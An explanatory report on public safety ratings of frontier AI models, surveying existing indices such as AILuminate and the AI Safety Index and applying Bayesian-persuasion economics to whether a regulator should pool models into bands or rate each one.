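# Public Safety Ratings of Frontier AI Models: When to Use a Few Bands and When to Rate Each Model

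## What public safety ratings of AI models are

A regulator that has tested AI models for safety has to decide how much of what it found to publish. It can publish each model's result as precisely as it knows it, or it can sort the models into a few groups, such as "approved" and "below standard", and publish only each model's group. Grouping deliberately withholds information, but economists who study ratings have worked out conditions under which it helps people make better choices.

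A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and its developer is the company that trains it. A user chooses a model for their own work, such as an accountant who picks a chatbot to help with tax questions. A deployer builds a model into a product or service for other people, such as a bank that runs a customer-service assistant on it. A rating is a public statement about one model's safety that a rater issues under a rule it announced in advance.

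Suppose the regulator measures how often each of four models helps with a harmful request, and gets 1%, 2%, 4% and 9%. If it publishes those numbers, it is rating each model, which economists call full disclosure. If it instead approves every model below a cutoff of 5%, the first three models share a band, meaning they receive the same rating even though their measured safety differs. This is called pooling. Someone who sees only "approved" cannot tell the 1% model from the 4% one.

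### The ratings that exist in late 2026

Sinha and Croak (2023), in *Supporting benchmarks for AI safety with MLCommons*, pointed to the five-star safety rating that car makers advertise and noted that AI had no similar standard. Several now exist, though private organisations issue the ones described below and developers don't have to take part.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on nine developers under 37 indicators in six domains, which range from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they know, against a written absolute standard, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to the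 scale American universities use, where an A is worth 4.0, a C+ 2.3 and an F 0. It averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the domains.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
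| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) |

In the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI scored just above 2.3, the cutoff for a C+. Half a year later its score was 0.03 points lower, and it lost the C+. A fall that small could easily come from the two indicators and the one panel member that the institute had added in between. Larger differences can also fall within one grade. In the winter edition, Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+ with scores 0.36 points apart, and four companies with scores from 1.02 to 1.17 all received a D. The institute prints each score next to the letter, so these companies are grouped together only for readers who look at the letter alone.

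The larger difficulty for someone choosing a model is that results on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, make up only a small part of the grade. They are four of the nine indicators in one domain, Current Harms, which counts for a sixth of the total. Meta comes fourth overall, ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but it has a D- in Current Harms, where each of those two has a C-. Current Harms also covers military use and the handling of past incidents, so even that grade only partly reflects how a model behaves. Two models from the same developer don't get separate grades. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reasonably calls the index more useful for judging how a vendor governs itself than for ranking products.

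Five of the nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and the experts graded the other four on public material. Not answering may still lower a company's grade, because answering is itself one of the indicators and because, as the institute concedes, it is hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice from the outside.

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026, rates models themselves. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index is meant to help users and decision-makers choose a model that suits them. It combines five evaluations, four of which build on public tests: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The company wrote the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether a model keeps refusing when users try common tricks to get round the refusal.

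A model that refused everything would look perfectly safe on a test made only of harmful requests, so the index also contains harmless requests of the same type. FORTRESS is a simple example of this approach. According to Scale AI, each of its hostile prompts has a benign counterpart. The index's final score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on the refusals. With illustrative weights of two to one, a model that refuses every request scores 67 out of 100, while one that refuses 90% of the harmful requests and answers 90% of the harmless ones scores 90.

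Artificial Analysis deliberately kept the scope narrow. It began with harms that almost everyone condemns and left out areas such as bias and manipulation, where people disagree about the right answer, and data privacy, where much depends on context. It tests closed models through the developer's own service. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so Artificial Analysis runs those models itself. It adds no safety filter, because a determined attacker wouldn't use one either. A hospital that puts a good filter in front of an open-weight model may therefore have a safer system than the published score suggests. Neither method requires the developer to sign up.

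The clearest banded scheme is AILuminate, which rates AI systems in five grades. It is run by MLCommons, an industry association that also runs speed benchmarks for AI hardware. MLCommons president Peter Mattson told AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) that the aim was to turn test results into "something that a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with". According to MLCommons, the test for each language has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 secret ones for the official run, spread over twelve kinds of hazard. Other AI models, tuned for the job, judge which responses break the rules.

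The grades compare a system with a reference. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the reference combines the two best performers among open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A system is "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many violating responses as the reference, "Fair" if it gives more than one and a half times as many, "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many, and "Very Good" if it gives fewer than half as many. Only "Excellent" has an absolute cutoff, which requires that fewer than 0.1% of responses violate the standard. If 2% of the reference's responses violated the standard, "Good" would run from 1% to 3%, so one "Good" system could give violating responses three times as often as another.

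Relative cutoffs also move, so a system that hasn't changed could lose a grade if MLCommons rebuilt the reference from better models. MLCommons therefore warns that a good grade means a system's risk is no higher than the reference's within the tested scope, not that the system is free of risk. In its first list of fifteen systems, four were "Very Good", eight "Good", two "Fair" and one "Poor", and none reached "Excellent". Two models from Mistral appear twice, as "Fair" on their own and as "Good" with a filter on their output. The grade applies to the whole system that MLCommons tested, so a deployer who removes the filter can't rely on the "Good" grade.

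That list covers models from 2024, so it is of little help to anyone choosing a model in December 2026. MLCommons (2025) later graded more models and began work with an Indian trade association on tests in Hindi. Developers can ask for their own systems to be tested. MLCommons requires any developer that advertises a published grade to name the system, the language, the benchmark and version, and the date on which it looked up the grade. In February MLCommons (2026) announced a voluntary programme, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm, to condense benchmark results into a simpler risk label for purchasing departments and other non-specialists.

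Other raters use finer scales or show both bands and scores. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* uses fixed cutoffs for its letter grades (80 points for an A, 65 for a B and 50 for a C) and prints the score beside the letter. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, averages six tests of risky behaviour into a number from 0 to 100, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a percentage for each model on each test, and FAR.AI ranks the safeguards of four frontier models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Most raters of models publish about as much detail as they have. Only AILuminate now comes close to the pooling that a regulator might choose.

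### Other things called tiers

People also speak of tiers and levels when they mean something quite different from a rating.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, for instance in helping someone attack computer networks. Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that say what they will do once a model reaches such a level. Crossing the threshold is supposed to trigger safeguards, and someone who works for the developer has to act on it. Thresholds vary in how well they work. The Future of Life Institute advises Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and it found no procedure at xAI that ties a crossed threshold to the decision to deploy.

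By contrast, a statute that creates a legal class defines a category of models or developers and imposes duties on those in it, such as reporting serious incidents. The laws that the institute's reviewers received as background include California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

A public safety rating has no automatic consequences. It has an effect only if somebody reads it and chooses differently as a result, and the economics of rating design is about tiers of this kind. In this report, "approved" is a label, not a licence, and anyone may still use a model that the regulator has rated "below standard". If a law banned those models, the band would become a legal class, and the question would mainly be how to enforce the ban rather than how people respond to information. A model's rating also need not match its legal class or its tier in its developer's framework. A very capable model may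 cross every threshold in that framework and fall into the strictest legal class, and still earn the best safety rating on the market because its safeguards work.

### How a rating changes beliefs

A rating has an effect only through what people believe, so the theory starts with beliefs. A user's prior is how likely they think a model is to be safe enough before they see the rating. The rating is a public signal, meaning that everybody sees it and that it depends on the test results. The user's belief after seeing the rating is the posterior, and Bayes' rule is the correct way to update the prior to reach it.

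Take a clinic that wants a model to answer patients' questions. Ten models are on the market. The clinic knows that six of them would be safe enough for this purpose, but it has no idea which six, so for any given model its prior is 0.6. The regulator tests all ten and announces beforehand that it will approve the best eight. The six that would suit the clinic are among those eight, together with two that would not. When the clinic sees that a model is approved, it should reason as follows:

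P(safe enough | approved) = P(approved | safe enough) × P(safe enough) / P(approved) = 1 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75

For a model that the regulator has rated "below standard", the posterior is zero, since neither of the two rejected models would do.

The average of the two posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, equals the prior: 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6. This is true of every rating rule, provided that people know the rule and update correctly. So a regulator can't raise the public's confidence in the whole market by approving more models. Its choice of rule only determines how far apart the ratings spread people's beliefs. If it approved all ten models, an approval would leave the clinic's belief at 0.6. If it approved only the best six, an approval would raise that belief to 1.

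The clinic's calculation depends on three assumptions. The first is that the clinic has read the rule as well as the label. The second is commitment, meaning that the regulator can fix its rule in advance and will follow it whatever the tests show. If the regulator quietly approved a ninth model, the 0.75 would be wrong. The third is that the clinic has no outside information, which is anything it learns about a model's safety from a source other than the regulator. If the clinic could also see the Artificial Analysis scores, it might well be able to pick out the two weaker models in the approved band, and the regulator's pooling would have achieved very little.

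### Two yardsticks for steering

Whether one rule steers people more efficiently than another depends on how we define a good outcome, and there are two sensible definitions.

The narrower measure is what users and deployers gain from the models they choose, minus any harm those models do to them. The wider measure counts everyone, so it also includes developers' gains and costs and subtracts external harm, which is harm from a model's use to people other than the user or deployer who chose it. By either measure, a rule steers efficiently if no other rule available to the regulator would lead to choices with a higher expected total.

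Existing ratings combine a model's effects on its users with its effects on other people. Refusing to help with a biological weapon mostly protects people the user doesn't know, while answering a harmless chemistry question benefits the user. The Artificial Analysis index averages both into one number. AILuminate's hazard list runs from weapons of mass destruction to unqualified medical advice, where the person most at risk is often the user. As a result, users who want to know only whether a model is good for them get a rating that partly reflects its effects on other people, and regulators concerned with the public get one that partly reflects convenience for users.

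The two yardsticks can rank the same models differently. Suppose a retailer can build its shopping assistant on either of two models. The first is worth 100 to the retailer and does 50 worth of harm to outsiders, perhaps because fraudsters can easily use it against other shops. The second is worth 90 and does 10 worth of harm. The first model is better by the narrow yardstick, 100 against 90, but worse by the wide one, which subtracts the harm to outsiders and gives 50 against 80, leaving aside the developers' own profits. A retailer that pays for none of the external harm will pick the first model even if the regulator publishes both figures exactly.

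## When pooling models into bands serves the public

A regulator that can neither tax the harm to other shops nor forbid the first model can still limit what the retailer knows. Suppose the rating is the retailer's only way to learn that the first model is worth 10 more to it than the second. If the regulator put both models in one band, the retailer would have no reason to prefer either and would choose at random. The expected value to society would rise from 50 to 65, while the retailer's would fall from 100 to 95.

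Economists study this kind of withholding under the name Bayesian persuasion. The theory covers any case in which one party decides what another learns and the other then acts on it.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, call the two parties the sender and the receiver. With safety ratings, these are the regulator and the user. In the paper's main example, the sender is a prosecutor who wants a conviction regardless of the truth, and the receiver is a judge who wants the right verdict. Both initially believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she is willing to convict only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

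The prosecutor chooses an investigation by deciding whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run. He must then report the full outcome truthfully, but he can choose an investigation that reveals more or less. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this choice a signal, a rule that fixes how likely each result is in each true state of the world. They assume that the sender, here the prosecutor, commits to the signal. This is a strong assumption, though they think it reasonable where a sender knows everything but can bind itself to a disclosure rule. Their examples are a school that grades coarsely and an agency that chooses a scoring procedure for hospitals. A regulator that announces bands before it tests any models is in the same position. If it can't keep to its rule, it can do no better than the theory predicts and may do worse.

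The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of defendants if the investigation always uncovers the truth. The prosecutor does best with a test that, out of every 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that half the people with incriminating results are guilty, which leaves her indifferent between convicting and acquitting. By convention, an indifferent judge does what the prosecutor prefers, so she convicts. She therefore convicts 60 defendants in 100, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor chose the test to get convictions.

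Her posterior is 0 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6. These average to the prior, since 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, just as the clinic's beliefs about approved and rejected models did. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule imposes no other restriction, so any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior can be produced by some signal. The sender therefore only has to find the best such distribution, rather than search through every conceivable test.

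The sender's best payoff can be found from a graph of its expected payoff at each posterior belief the receiver might hold, given how the receiver would act on that belief. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for every belief below 0.5 and 1 from there on, so at the prior of 0.3 he gets nothing. But if he splits the judge's belief between two points on either side of the prior, his expected payoff is the height at 0.3 of the straight line joining those points on the graph. The best he can do at any prior is the height of the concave closure, the lowest curve that never bends upward and never runs below the payoff graph. Here the closure rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, then stays flat. Its height at 0.3 is 0.6, which is the conviction rate. The sender gains from providing some information exactly when the closure lies above the payoff graph at the prior.

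The judge gains very little from the prosecutor's test. With it, she reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones. She would also have been right in 70 cases if she had acquitted everyone without any investigation. Unlike the prosecutor, a regulator cares partly about what happens to users. But the example shows that a rational, fully informed audience can get almost none of the benefit of a test.

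### When rating each model can't be beaten

If the regulator wants exactly what users want, no banding rule does better than rating each model. Users who see only a band have to treat all the models in it alike. With individual ratings, they could still do that, but they could also treat the models differently when that serves them better. Suppose two types of model are equally common, and users gain 3 from adopting one type and lose 1 from adopting the other. If both types share a band, the expected value of adopting a model is +1, so users adopt both. With separate ratings, they adopt only the better type and gain 1.5 on average.

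The same argument works on the graph. For any fixed choice, a user's expected payoff is a straight line in their belief. At each belief the user picks the choice with the highest line, so their payoff follows the upper edge of the lines, which is convex (it bends upward). Kamenica and Gentzkow show that full disclosure is optimal whenever the sender's payoff is convex in the receiver's beliefs. This holds even if users differ, because a sum of convex curves is also convex.

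The benchmark leaves out prices. *Designing Vertical Differentiation with Information* (Carnehl, Sobolev and colleagues, 2026) studies two competing firms whose product quality a third party makes public. Precise information helps buyers find the better product, but it also makes the products look more different, so the firms can charge more. Consumers do best when the third party withholds any information that would overturn the ranking they already believed in. A regulator that cared only about users could therefore still have a reason to withhold some information, although a result about two firms may not apply in a market with as many suppliers as AI has.

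Disagreement between the regulator and users isn't enough by itself to justify bands. In another example from Kamenica and Gentzkow, a lobbying group decides how revealing a study to commission for a politician, who will set policy at whatever level the evidence supports. The group's ideal policy is αω + (1 − α)ω\*, where ω is the best policy and ω\* is a fixed position the group favors. The group should commission a fully revealing study if α is above one half and no study if α is below one half. Its choice depends on how strongly it wants policy to respond to the facts, regardless of ω\*.

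The same applies to deployers. Suppose a bank spends more on safeguards the riskier it thinks its model is, but always spends a fixed amount less than the regulator would like. Pooling wouldn't raise the bank's average spending. It would only lead the bank to spend too much on the safer models and too little on the riskier ones, so the regulator should rate each model even though the two disagree about how much to spend.

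### How the shape of the payoff decides where to pool

Now suppose the regulator's payoff depends only on how safe users expect a model to be. Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk (2024), in *On Monotone Persuasion*, explain the choice with two types of model. Rating them separately gives the regulator the average of the payoffs at the two safety levels, while pooling them gives it the payoff at the average safety level. The average of the payoffs is higher where the payoff curve bends upward, so the regulator should separate the models there and pool them where the curve bends downward.

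In an invented example, four models have safety scores of 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each user has a minimum score below which they won't adopt a model, and most of these minimums lie in the middle of the scale. If users expect a model to score 40, 5% of them would adopt it. The share is 12% at 50, 30% at 60, 50% at 70, 70% at 80, 78% at 90 and 80% at 100. Adoption therefore follows an S-shaped curve, which steepens up to the middle of the scale and then flattens out.

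| What the regulator publishes | Average adoption across the four models |
|---|---|
| Every score | 46.25% |
| 40 and 60 separately, 80 and 100 in one band | 47.75% |
| 40 separately, the other three in one band | 53.75% |
| One band for all four | 50% |
| 40, 60 and 80 in one band, 100 separately | 42.5% |

If the regulator thinks people are too reluctant and wants as much adoption as possible, it should rate the worst model separately and pool the rest. Pooling lowers adoption of the best model from 80% to 70%, but raises adoption of the model that scored 60 by 40 percentage points. Overall adoption is then 53.75%, the highest that any division of this scale into bands can give. A regulator that wanted as little adoption as possible should instead pool the bottom three, which gives the lowest figure, 42.5%.

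Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2022), in *Censorship as optimal persuasion*, prove the general version. If the sender's payoff is S-shaped, the best rule reveals everything below a cutoff and pools everything above it, whatever the distribution of quality. If the S is inverted, the best rule pools the bottom and reveals the top. S-shaped payoffs arise when people's requirements cluster around one value, as in the example. They also arise when people choose with some randomness but pick the better option more often. *Less Rational, More Transparent* (2026) examines this case, again with a rule that pools the top.

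A sender that cares only about adoption is an extreme case. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk also consider a sender that cares about a weighted sum of adoption and the receiver's welfare. Under a mild condition on how people's requirements are distributed, the sender reveals less as the weight on the receiver's welfare falls. So a regulator mostly concerned with users should publish nearly everything, and the case for bands gets stronger as the regulator gives more weight to other aims.

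The prosecutor's test treats identical innocent defendants differently by chance, which a safety regulator could not easily do. *On Monotone Persuasion* says that bank regulators, too, may be unable to randomise scores credibly or to give a weaker bank a better score than a stronger one. It therefore considers only rules that cut the scale into intervals. With an S-shaped payoff and a limited number of types, the best such rule still pools the top of the scale. If the payoff bends down, then up, then down again, it can be best to pool the models at each end and rate those in the middle individually. That shape can arise when the public is polarised between very demanding and very undemanding people.

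### Three types of model

External harm complicates this because the regulator then cares which models people adopt, as well as how many. Suppose there are three equally likely types of model, again with invented numbers. All users are alike, and anyone who declines a model gets 0 and does no harm.

| Type of model | Value of adoption to the user | Value of adoption to society |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | −4 | −10 |
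| Middling | +1 | −1 |
| Safe | +2 | +2 |

Society's column includes the user, so the harm to outsiders is 2 from a middling model and 6 from an unsafe one. Users and society disagree only about the middling model, which users want to adopt even though it does more harm than good.

If the regulator rates each model, users adopt the middling and safe models. Users get (1 + 2)/3 = 1 on average, and society gets (−1 + 2)/3 = 1/3. Suppose instead that the regulator puts unsafe and middling models together in a "below standard" band. A model from that band is worth (−4 + 1)/2 = −1.5 to a user on average, so users decline it. They adopt only the safe models, and both users and society get 2/3.

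| Rule | Types that users adopt | Users | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each model | Middling, safe | 1 | 1/3 |
| Pool unsafe with middling | Safe | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Pool middling with safe | Middling, safe | 1 | 1/3 |
| Pool all three | None | 0 | 0 |

Users who know that some models in the band would leave them worse off by 4 avoid the whole band. Only beneficial adoptions remain, which is the best outcome for society here. The regulator achieves this without banning anything or charging anyone.

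The deterrence therefore comes entirely from the unsafe models. If a band holds u unsafe and m middling models, adopting one of them is worth (m − 4u)/(m + u) to a user on average. This is positive when m exceeds 4u, so the band deters adoption only while it holds at least one unsafe model for every four middling ones.

A ban on the worst models can therefore undo the benefit of pooling. Suppose a market has ten models of each type. With the band in place, users adopt only the ten safe models, and the total value to society of the adopted models is 20. Then another authority bans eight of the unsafe models, and the regulator keeps its bands as they were. "Below standard" now contains two unsafe and ten middling models, and its average value to a user is (−8 + 10)/12, or about +0.17. Users adopt all the remaining models, including the two unsafe ones, and the total falls to −20 − 10 + 20 =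 −10. If the authority had banned all ten unsafe models, the band would have contained only middling models. Users would have adopted them, and the total would have been 10, half of what it was before the ban.

The regulator can undo much of the harm by redrawing the band. Pooling the two unsafe models with up to eight middling ones deters users from adopting any of them, so the regulator should keep those ten in the band and move the best two middling models out. Users then adopt these two along with the safe models, and society's total payoff is 18. The concave closure gives the same answer. Let p be the share of unsafe models among all unsafe and middling ones. If the regulator pools them all, users adopt whenever p is below 1/5, and society's payoff per model falls from −1 at p = 0 to almost −2.8 just below 1/5. At 1/5 it jumps to 0, because users stop adopting. The closure replaces this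 dip with a straight line from −1 at p = 0 to 0 at p = 1/5. In the partial ban p is 1/6, where the line is at −1/6. Over twelve models that comes to −2, which is the harm from the two middling models moved out of the band.

*Information Nudges and Self-Control* (Mariotti, Schweizer and colleagues, 2021) finds a similar limit for people who give too much weight to immediate pleasure and don't know how harmful a product will be to them later. The best warning for them is to abstain if the risk is above some cutoff. A warning that covers too many low risks stops being credible, so it isn't always possible to warn everyone who would like to be warned, and a stronger bias toward the present shrinks the group that a warning can reach. No outsider is harmed here, but what people want in the moment conflicts with what is good for them over time, so bands can sometimes be right even for a regulator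 that cares only about users.

### When users are too cautious

Users can also be more reluctant to adopt a model than society would like. A hospital that uses a model to translate for its patients handles the complaints when something goes wrong, while most of the benefit goes to the patients. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that adoption is now worth −4, −1 and +2 to the user for unsafe, middling and safe models, and −10, +1 and +2 to society. Users and society again disagree only about middling models, but this time users decline them and society would like them to adopt.

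If the regulator rates each model, users adopt only the safe type, and users and society each get an average of 2/3. If the regulator puts middling and safe models together in an "approved" band, a model from that band is worth (−1 + 2)/2 = +0.5 to a user, so users adopt it. Society's average rises to (1 + 2)/3 = 1, but the users' average falls to (−1 + 2)/3 = 1/3.

People will adopt approved models only while the "approved" band holds at most two middling models for every safe one. If 25 middling models and ten safe ones were on the market and the regulator approved all of them, an approved model would be worth (20 − 25)/35 to a user, which is negative. People would then reject even the safe models, and society would get nothing, whereas individual ratings would have produced a value of 20. When a "below standard" band stops deterring people, they instead adopt unsafe models. Either band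 can fail without any change in the rule, because developers release new models and withdraw old ones, so the regulator would have to keep checking the mix.

### When the regulator and users weigh models differently

All the users in these examples switch from declining to adopting at the same point. Onuchic and Ray (2020), in *Conveying Value Via Categories*, study a case where the response is gradual. A seller sorts objects into categories, and the buyer pays the expected value of an object in the announced category, so a small change in belief changes the price a little. Seller and buyer may weigh the qualities differently, either because they hold different priors or because the seller gains more from a good impression of some qualities than of others. If both use the same weights, the seller neither gains nor loses from sorting, because the average belief is the same however the objects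 are sorted.

Suppose three equally common types of model have qualities 1, 2 and 3, and a regulator gives weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the quality users expect from each. The regulator might care most about the middle type because small clinics can afford it. If it rates each model separately, its score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.1. If it pools the top two types, users expect a quality of 2.5 from both, and its score rises to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.2.

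Onuchic and Ray turn this into a general method. The designer orders the objects from worst to best and plots its own accumulated weight against the accumulated share of objects as the audience sees it. In the example, the line passes through 0.2 at one third and 0.7 at two thirds, and ends at 1. The designer then draws the highest convex curve that fits underneath. The designer should pool objects where the curve lies below the line and reveal them where the two coincide. Here the curve lies below the line over the top two types, because a straight line from 0.2 to 1 passes through 0.6 at two thirds, which is below 0.7. Full disclosure is optimal only if the designer's weight relative to the audience's never falls as quality rises.

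By that condition, pooling should hurt society in the three-type example with external harm if users respond gradually, because society's values of −10, −1 and +2 rise with the users' values of −4, +1 and +2. Suppose half of users adopt a model with an expected value of 0, and each extra unit of value adds 10 percentage points. With individual ratings, 10% adopt the unsafe model, 60% the middling one and 70% the safe one. Society's total over the three types is 0.1 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−1) + 0.7 × 2 = −0.2. If the regulator pools unsafe with middling, 35% of users adopt each of them, and society's total falls to 0.35 × (−10) + 0.35 × (−1) + 0.7 × 2 = −2.45. The band still discourages people from adopting middling models, but it more than triples the adoption of unsafe ones.

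The case for the "below standard" band depends heavily on whether most users refuse every model in it. A hospital group that buys under one written standard probably comes close to doing so, but millions of individual subscribers probably don't, since some of them will try almost anything.

Where responses are gradual, pooling works better if the models that are worth more to users are worth less to society. The retailer's two models fit this pattern. *Optimal Information Disclosure* (Rayo and Segal, 2010) analyses it for a sender who profits when people accept its offers. The sender pools offers that the receiver likes but that earn little ("baits") with offers that earn more but that the receiver likes less ("switches"). A regulator could pool models in the same way, with value to society in place of profit.

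Rayo and Segal let the sender combine any offers, but Onuchic and Ray allow only categories that are unbroken intervals of quality. Onuchic and Ray give two reasons for this restriction. If a credit-rating agency gave one issuer a worse rating than another with riskier debt, the issuer could sue. And if better students could get the same grade as weaker ones with less work, they would do less work. The lawsuit argument also applies to a developer whose model scored higher than a rival's but received a lower band.

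Onuchic and Ray also find that pooling is more common than revealing in a precise sense. If you swap the designer's and audience's weights in any problem, every quality is pooled in at least one of the two versions, and usually some qualities are pooled in both. But their result does not support a scale made up only of bands, because if the weights vary smoothly, any two bands are separated by a stretch where each object gets its own rating. They compare these stretches to the plus and minus signs on school grades and to the "outlook" that credit raters add when a rating may soon change. AILuminate's five adjoining grades have no such stretch.

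### Does pooling manipulate users?

A regulator that pools models into bands knows which ones are middling and withholds this from people who would act on it. That looks like manipulation, even though everything the regulator publishes is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes the worry that even purely informational nudges may manipulate through the choice of what to present. Breakey's *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (2023) argues that leaving out true and relevant evidence to win someone over usually wrongs them, even when the persuader sincerely believes the conclusion, because it disrespects the other person's consent and ability to think for themselves.

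The regulator can reply that it hides neither its rule nor its purpose. Breakey argues that the charge is harder to sustain when people know that someone is withholding evidence from them. For example, judges tell jurors that certain evidence, such as a defendant's past misconduct, may be kept out, so jurors can allow for it. Breakey also proposes a "sunlight test", which manipulation fails because manipulation works only on people who don't understand what is going on. Bayesian persuasion passes, since the judge in the prosecutor's example still convicts when she knows how his test works and why he chose it. Likewise, users who know exactly how a band was drawn will still decline an average model from it, and their beliefs will be correct on average.

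Rational users are also never worse off on average than if the regulator had published nothing, because they could always ignore the rating. In both three-type examples, users without ratings would decline every model and get 0, whereas with the bands they get 2/3 in one example and 1/3 in the other. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that if persuasion systematically harms its audience, limited rationality may be at work. This could well happen with a label like "approved", because the defence from openness fails for people who take the label to mean simply "safe", as some will.

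But users still do worse by their own measure than they would have with the exact ratings that the regulator could have published. Their average payoff falls from 1 to 2/3 in the example with external harm, and from 2/3 to 1/3 in the example with overcautious users. A hospital whose beliefs are correct on average can still adopt an approved model that turns out to be middling, and lose 1 that an exact rating would have saved it. The regulator withheld that rating because it would have led the hospital to the right choice for itself, so it would be odd for the regulator to reply that the rating would have misled the hospital.

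Openness about the banding rule doesn't settle the matter either. The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, and by that definition a public banding rule isn't manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nagging and guilt trips are visible, yet most people still call them manipulative. Breakey's defence also depends partly on people being able to look elsewhere for the full story once they know they aren't getting it. Users who find it escape the band's effect, so the easier it is to find, the less the regulator achieves by pooling.

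The regulator's motives also matter. Sunstein (2023), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, finds the ethical objections to manipulation stronger when manipulators act out of self-interest and when they succeed in bypassing people's deliberation. A regulator that pools models to protect outsiders does neither, but one that pools them to spare a national champion embarrassment could be accused of self-interest.

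In both examples, users lose 1/3 on average and other people gain 2/3, but the "below standard" band is much easier to defend. There, users lose a benefit they could have had only by harming others, and nobody has a strong claim to information for that purpose. With the "approved" band, the regulator gets users to bear a loss for other people's benefit without asking them. It would be fairer to rate each model and pay hospitals to adopt the middling ones. In the example, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 for each middling model would be enough, and other people would gain 2.

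## How many bands are enough and where to cut them

A regulator that wants users to know as much as possible may still publish bands, because a scale with a few steps fits on a label and in a purchasing rule, and many users won't take in more. Pooling models into bands then only loses information, so the regulator should look for the cutoffs that lose the least. *Coarse Grades* suggests that simple labels are also common because certification is often voluntary and certifiers need firms to cooperate at some expense. That reason doesn't apply to a regulator that can test models without the developer's consent.

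### The midpoint rule

Hopenhayn and Saeedi (2026), in *Optimal Simple Ratings*, calculate how much of the advantage of full disclosure over no ratings remains with only a few bands. An earlier version, *Optimal Ratings and Market Outcomes* (2019), sets out the model in full. In the model, many firms with identical costs sell products that differ only in quality. Buyers all value quality equally and know nothing about a product except its rating, so they pay one unit more for each extra unit of expected quality. A firm with a better rating therefore gets a higher price and produces more. Finer ratings shift sales from worse firms to better ones, which always raises the combined gains of buyers and sellers, so full disclosure is best.

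The best bands are unbroken intervals of quality, so the regulator only has to choose the cutoffs. If two bands overlap, some firms in the lower band are better than some in the upper one. The regulator can re-sort these firms, keeping each band the same size but putting all the better firms in the upper one. The average qualities of the two bands then move further apart, buyers learn more, and total gains rise.

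They are easy to find if supply is linear, meaning that each extra unit of price raises a firm's output by the same amount. A firm of quality z in a band with average quality M produces as if its quality were M. Its output is off by an amount proportional to the gap between z and M, and the resulting loss is proportional to the square of that gap. A firm right at the cutoff should therefore go into whichever band has the nearer average. This puts the cutoff halfway between the averages of the two bands:

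cutoff = (average of the lower band + average of the upper band) / 2

The same condition defines k-means clustering, a standard statistical method that sorts numbers into k groups to minimize the total squared distance between each number and its group's average. A regulator could run it on test scores without knowing costs or demand. The bands capture a share of the gain from full disclosure equal to the variance between bands divided by the total variance.

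If quality is spread evenly over a scale, the best n bands each cover 1/n of it, so the variance within each band is 1/n² of the total. The bands therefore capture 1 − 1/n² of the variance, which is 75% for two bands and 96% for five. Hopenhayn and Saeedi computed this share for other distributions, and some of their results appear below next to the uniform case.

| Distribution of quality | 2 bands | 3 bands | 5 bands | 10 bands |
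|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 75% | 89% | 96% | 99% |
| Exponential | 65% | 82% | 93% | 98% |
| Log-normal, with a long upper tail | 55% | 75% | 89% | 97% |
| Pareto, with a heavier upper tail | 46% | 68% | 84% | 94% |
| eBay sellers, by positive feedback | 66% | 83% | 93% | 98% |

Hopenhayn and Saeedi find that two bands capture at least 50% of the benefit of rating each model whenever the distribution has a log-concave density, and that five bands typically capture over 90%. A density is log-concave if its logarithm never bends upward, so it has a single peak and no heavy tails. The uniform, normal and exponential distributions qualify. The Pareto distribution doesn't, and two bands capture less than half of the benefit for it.

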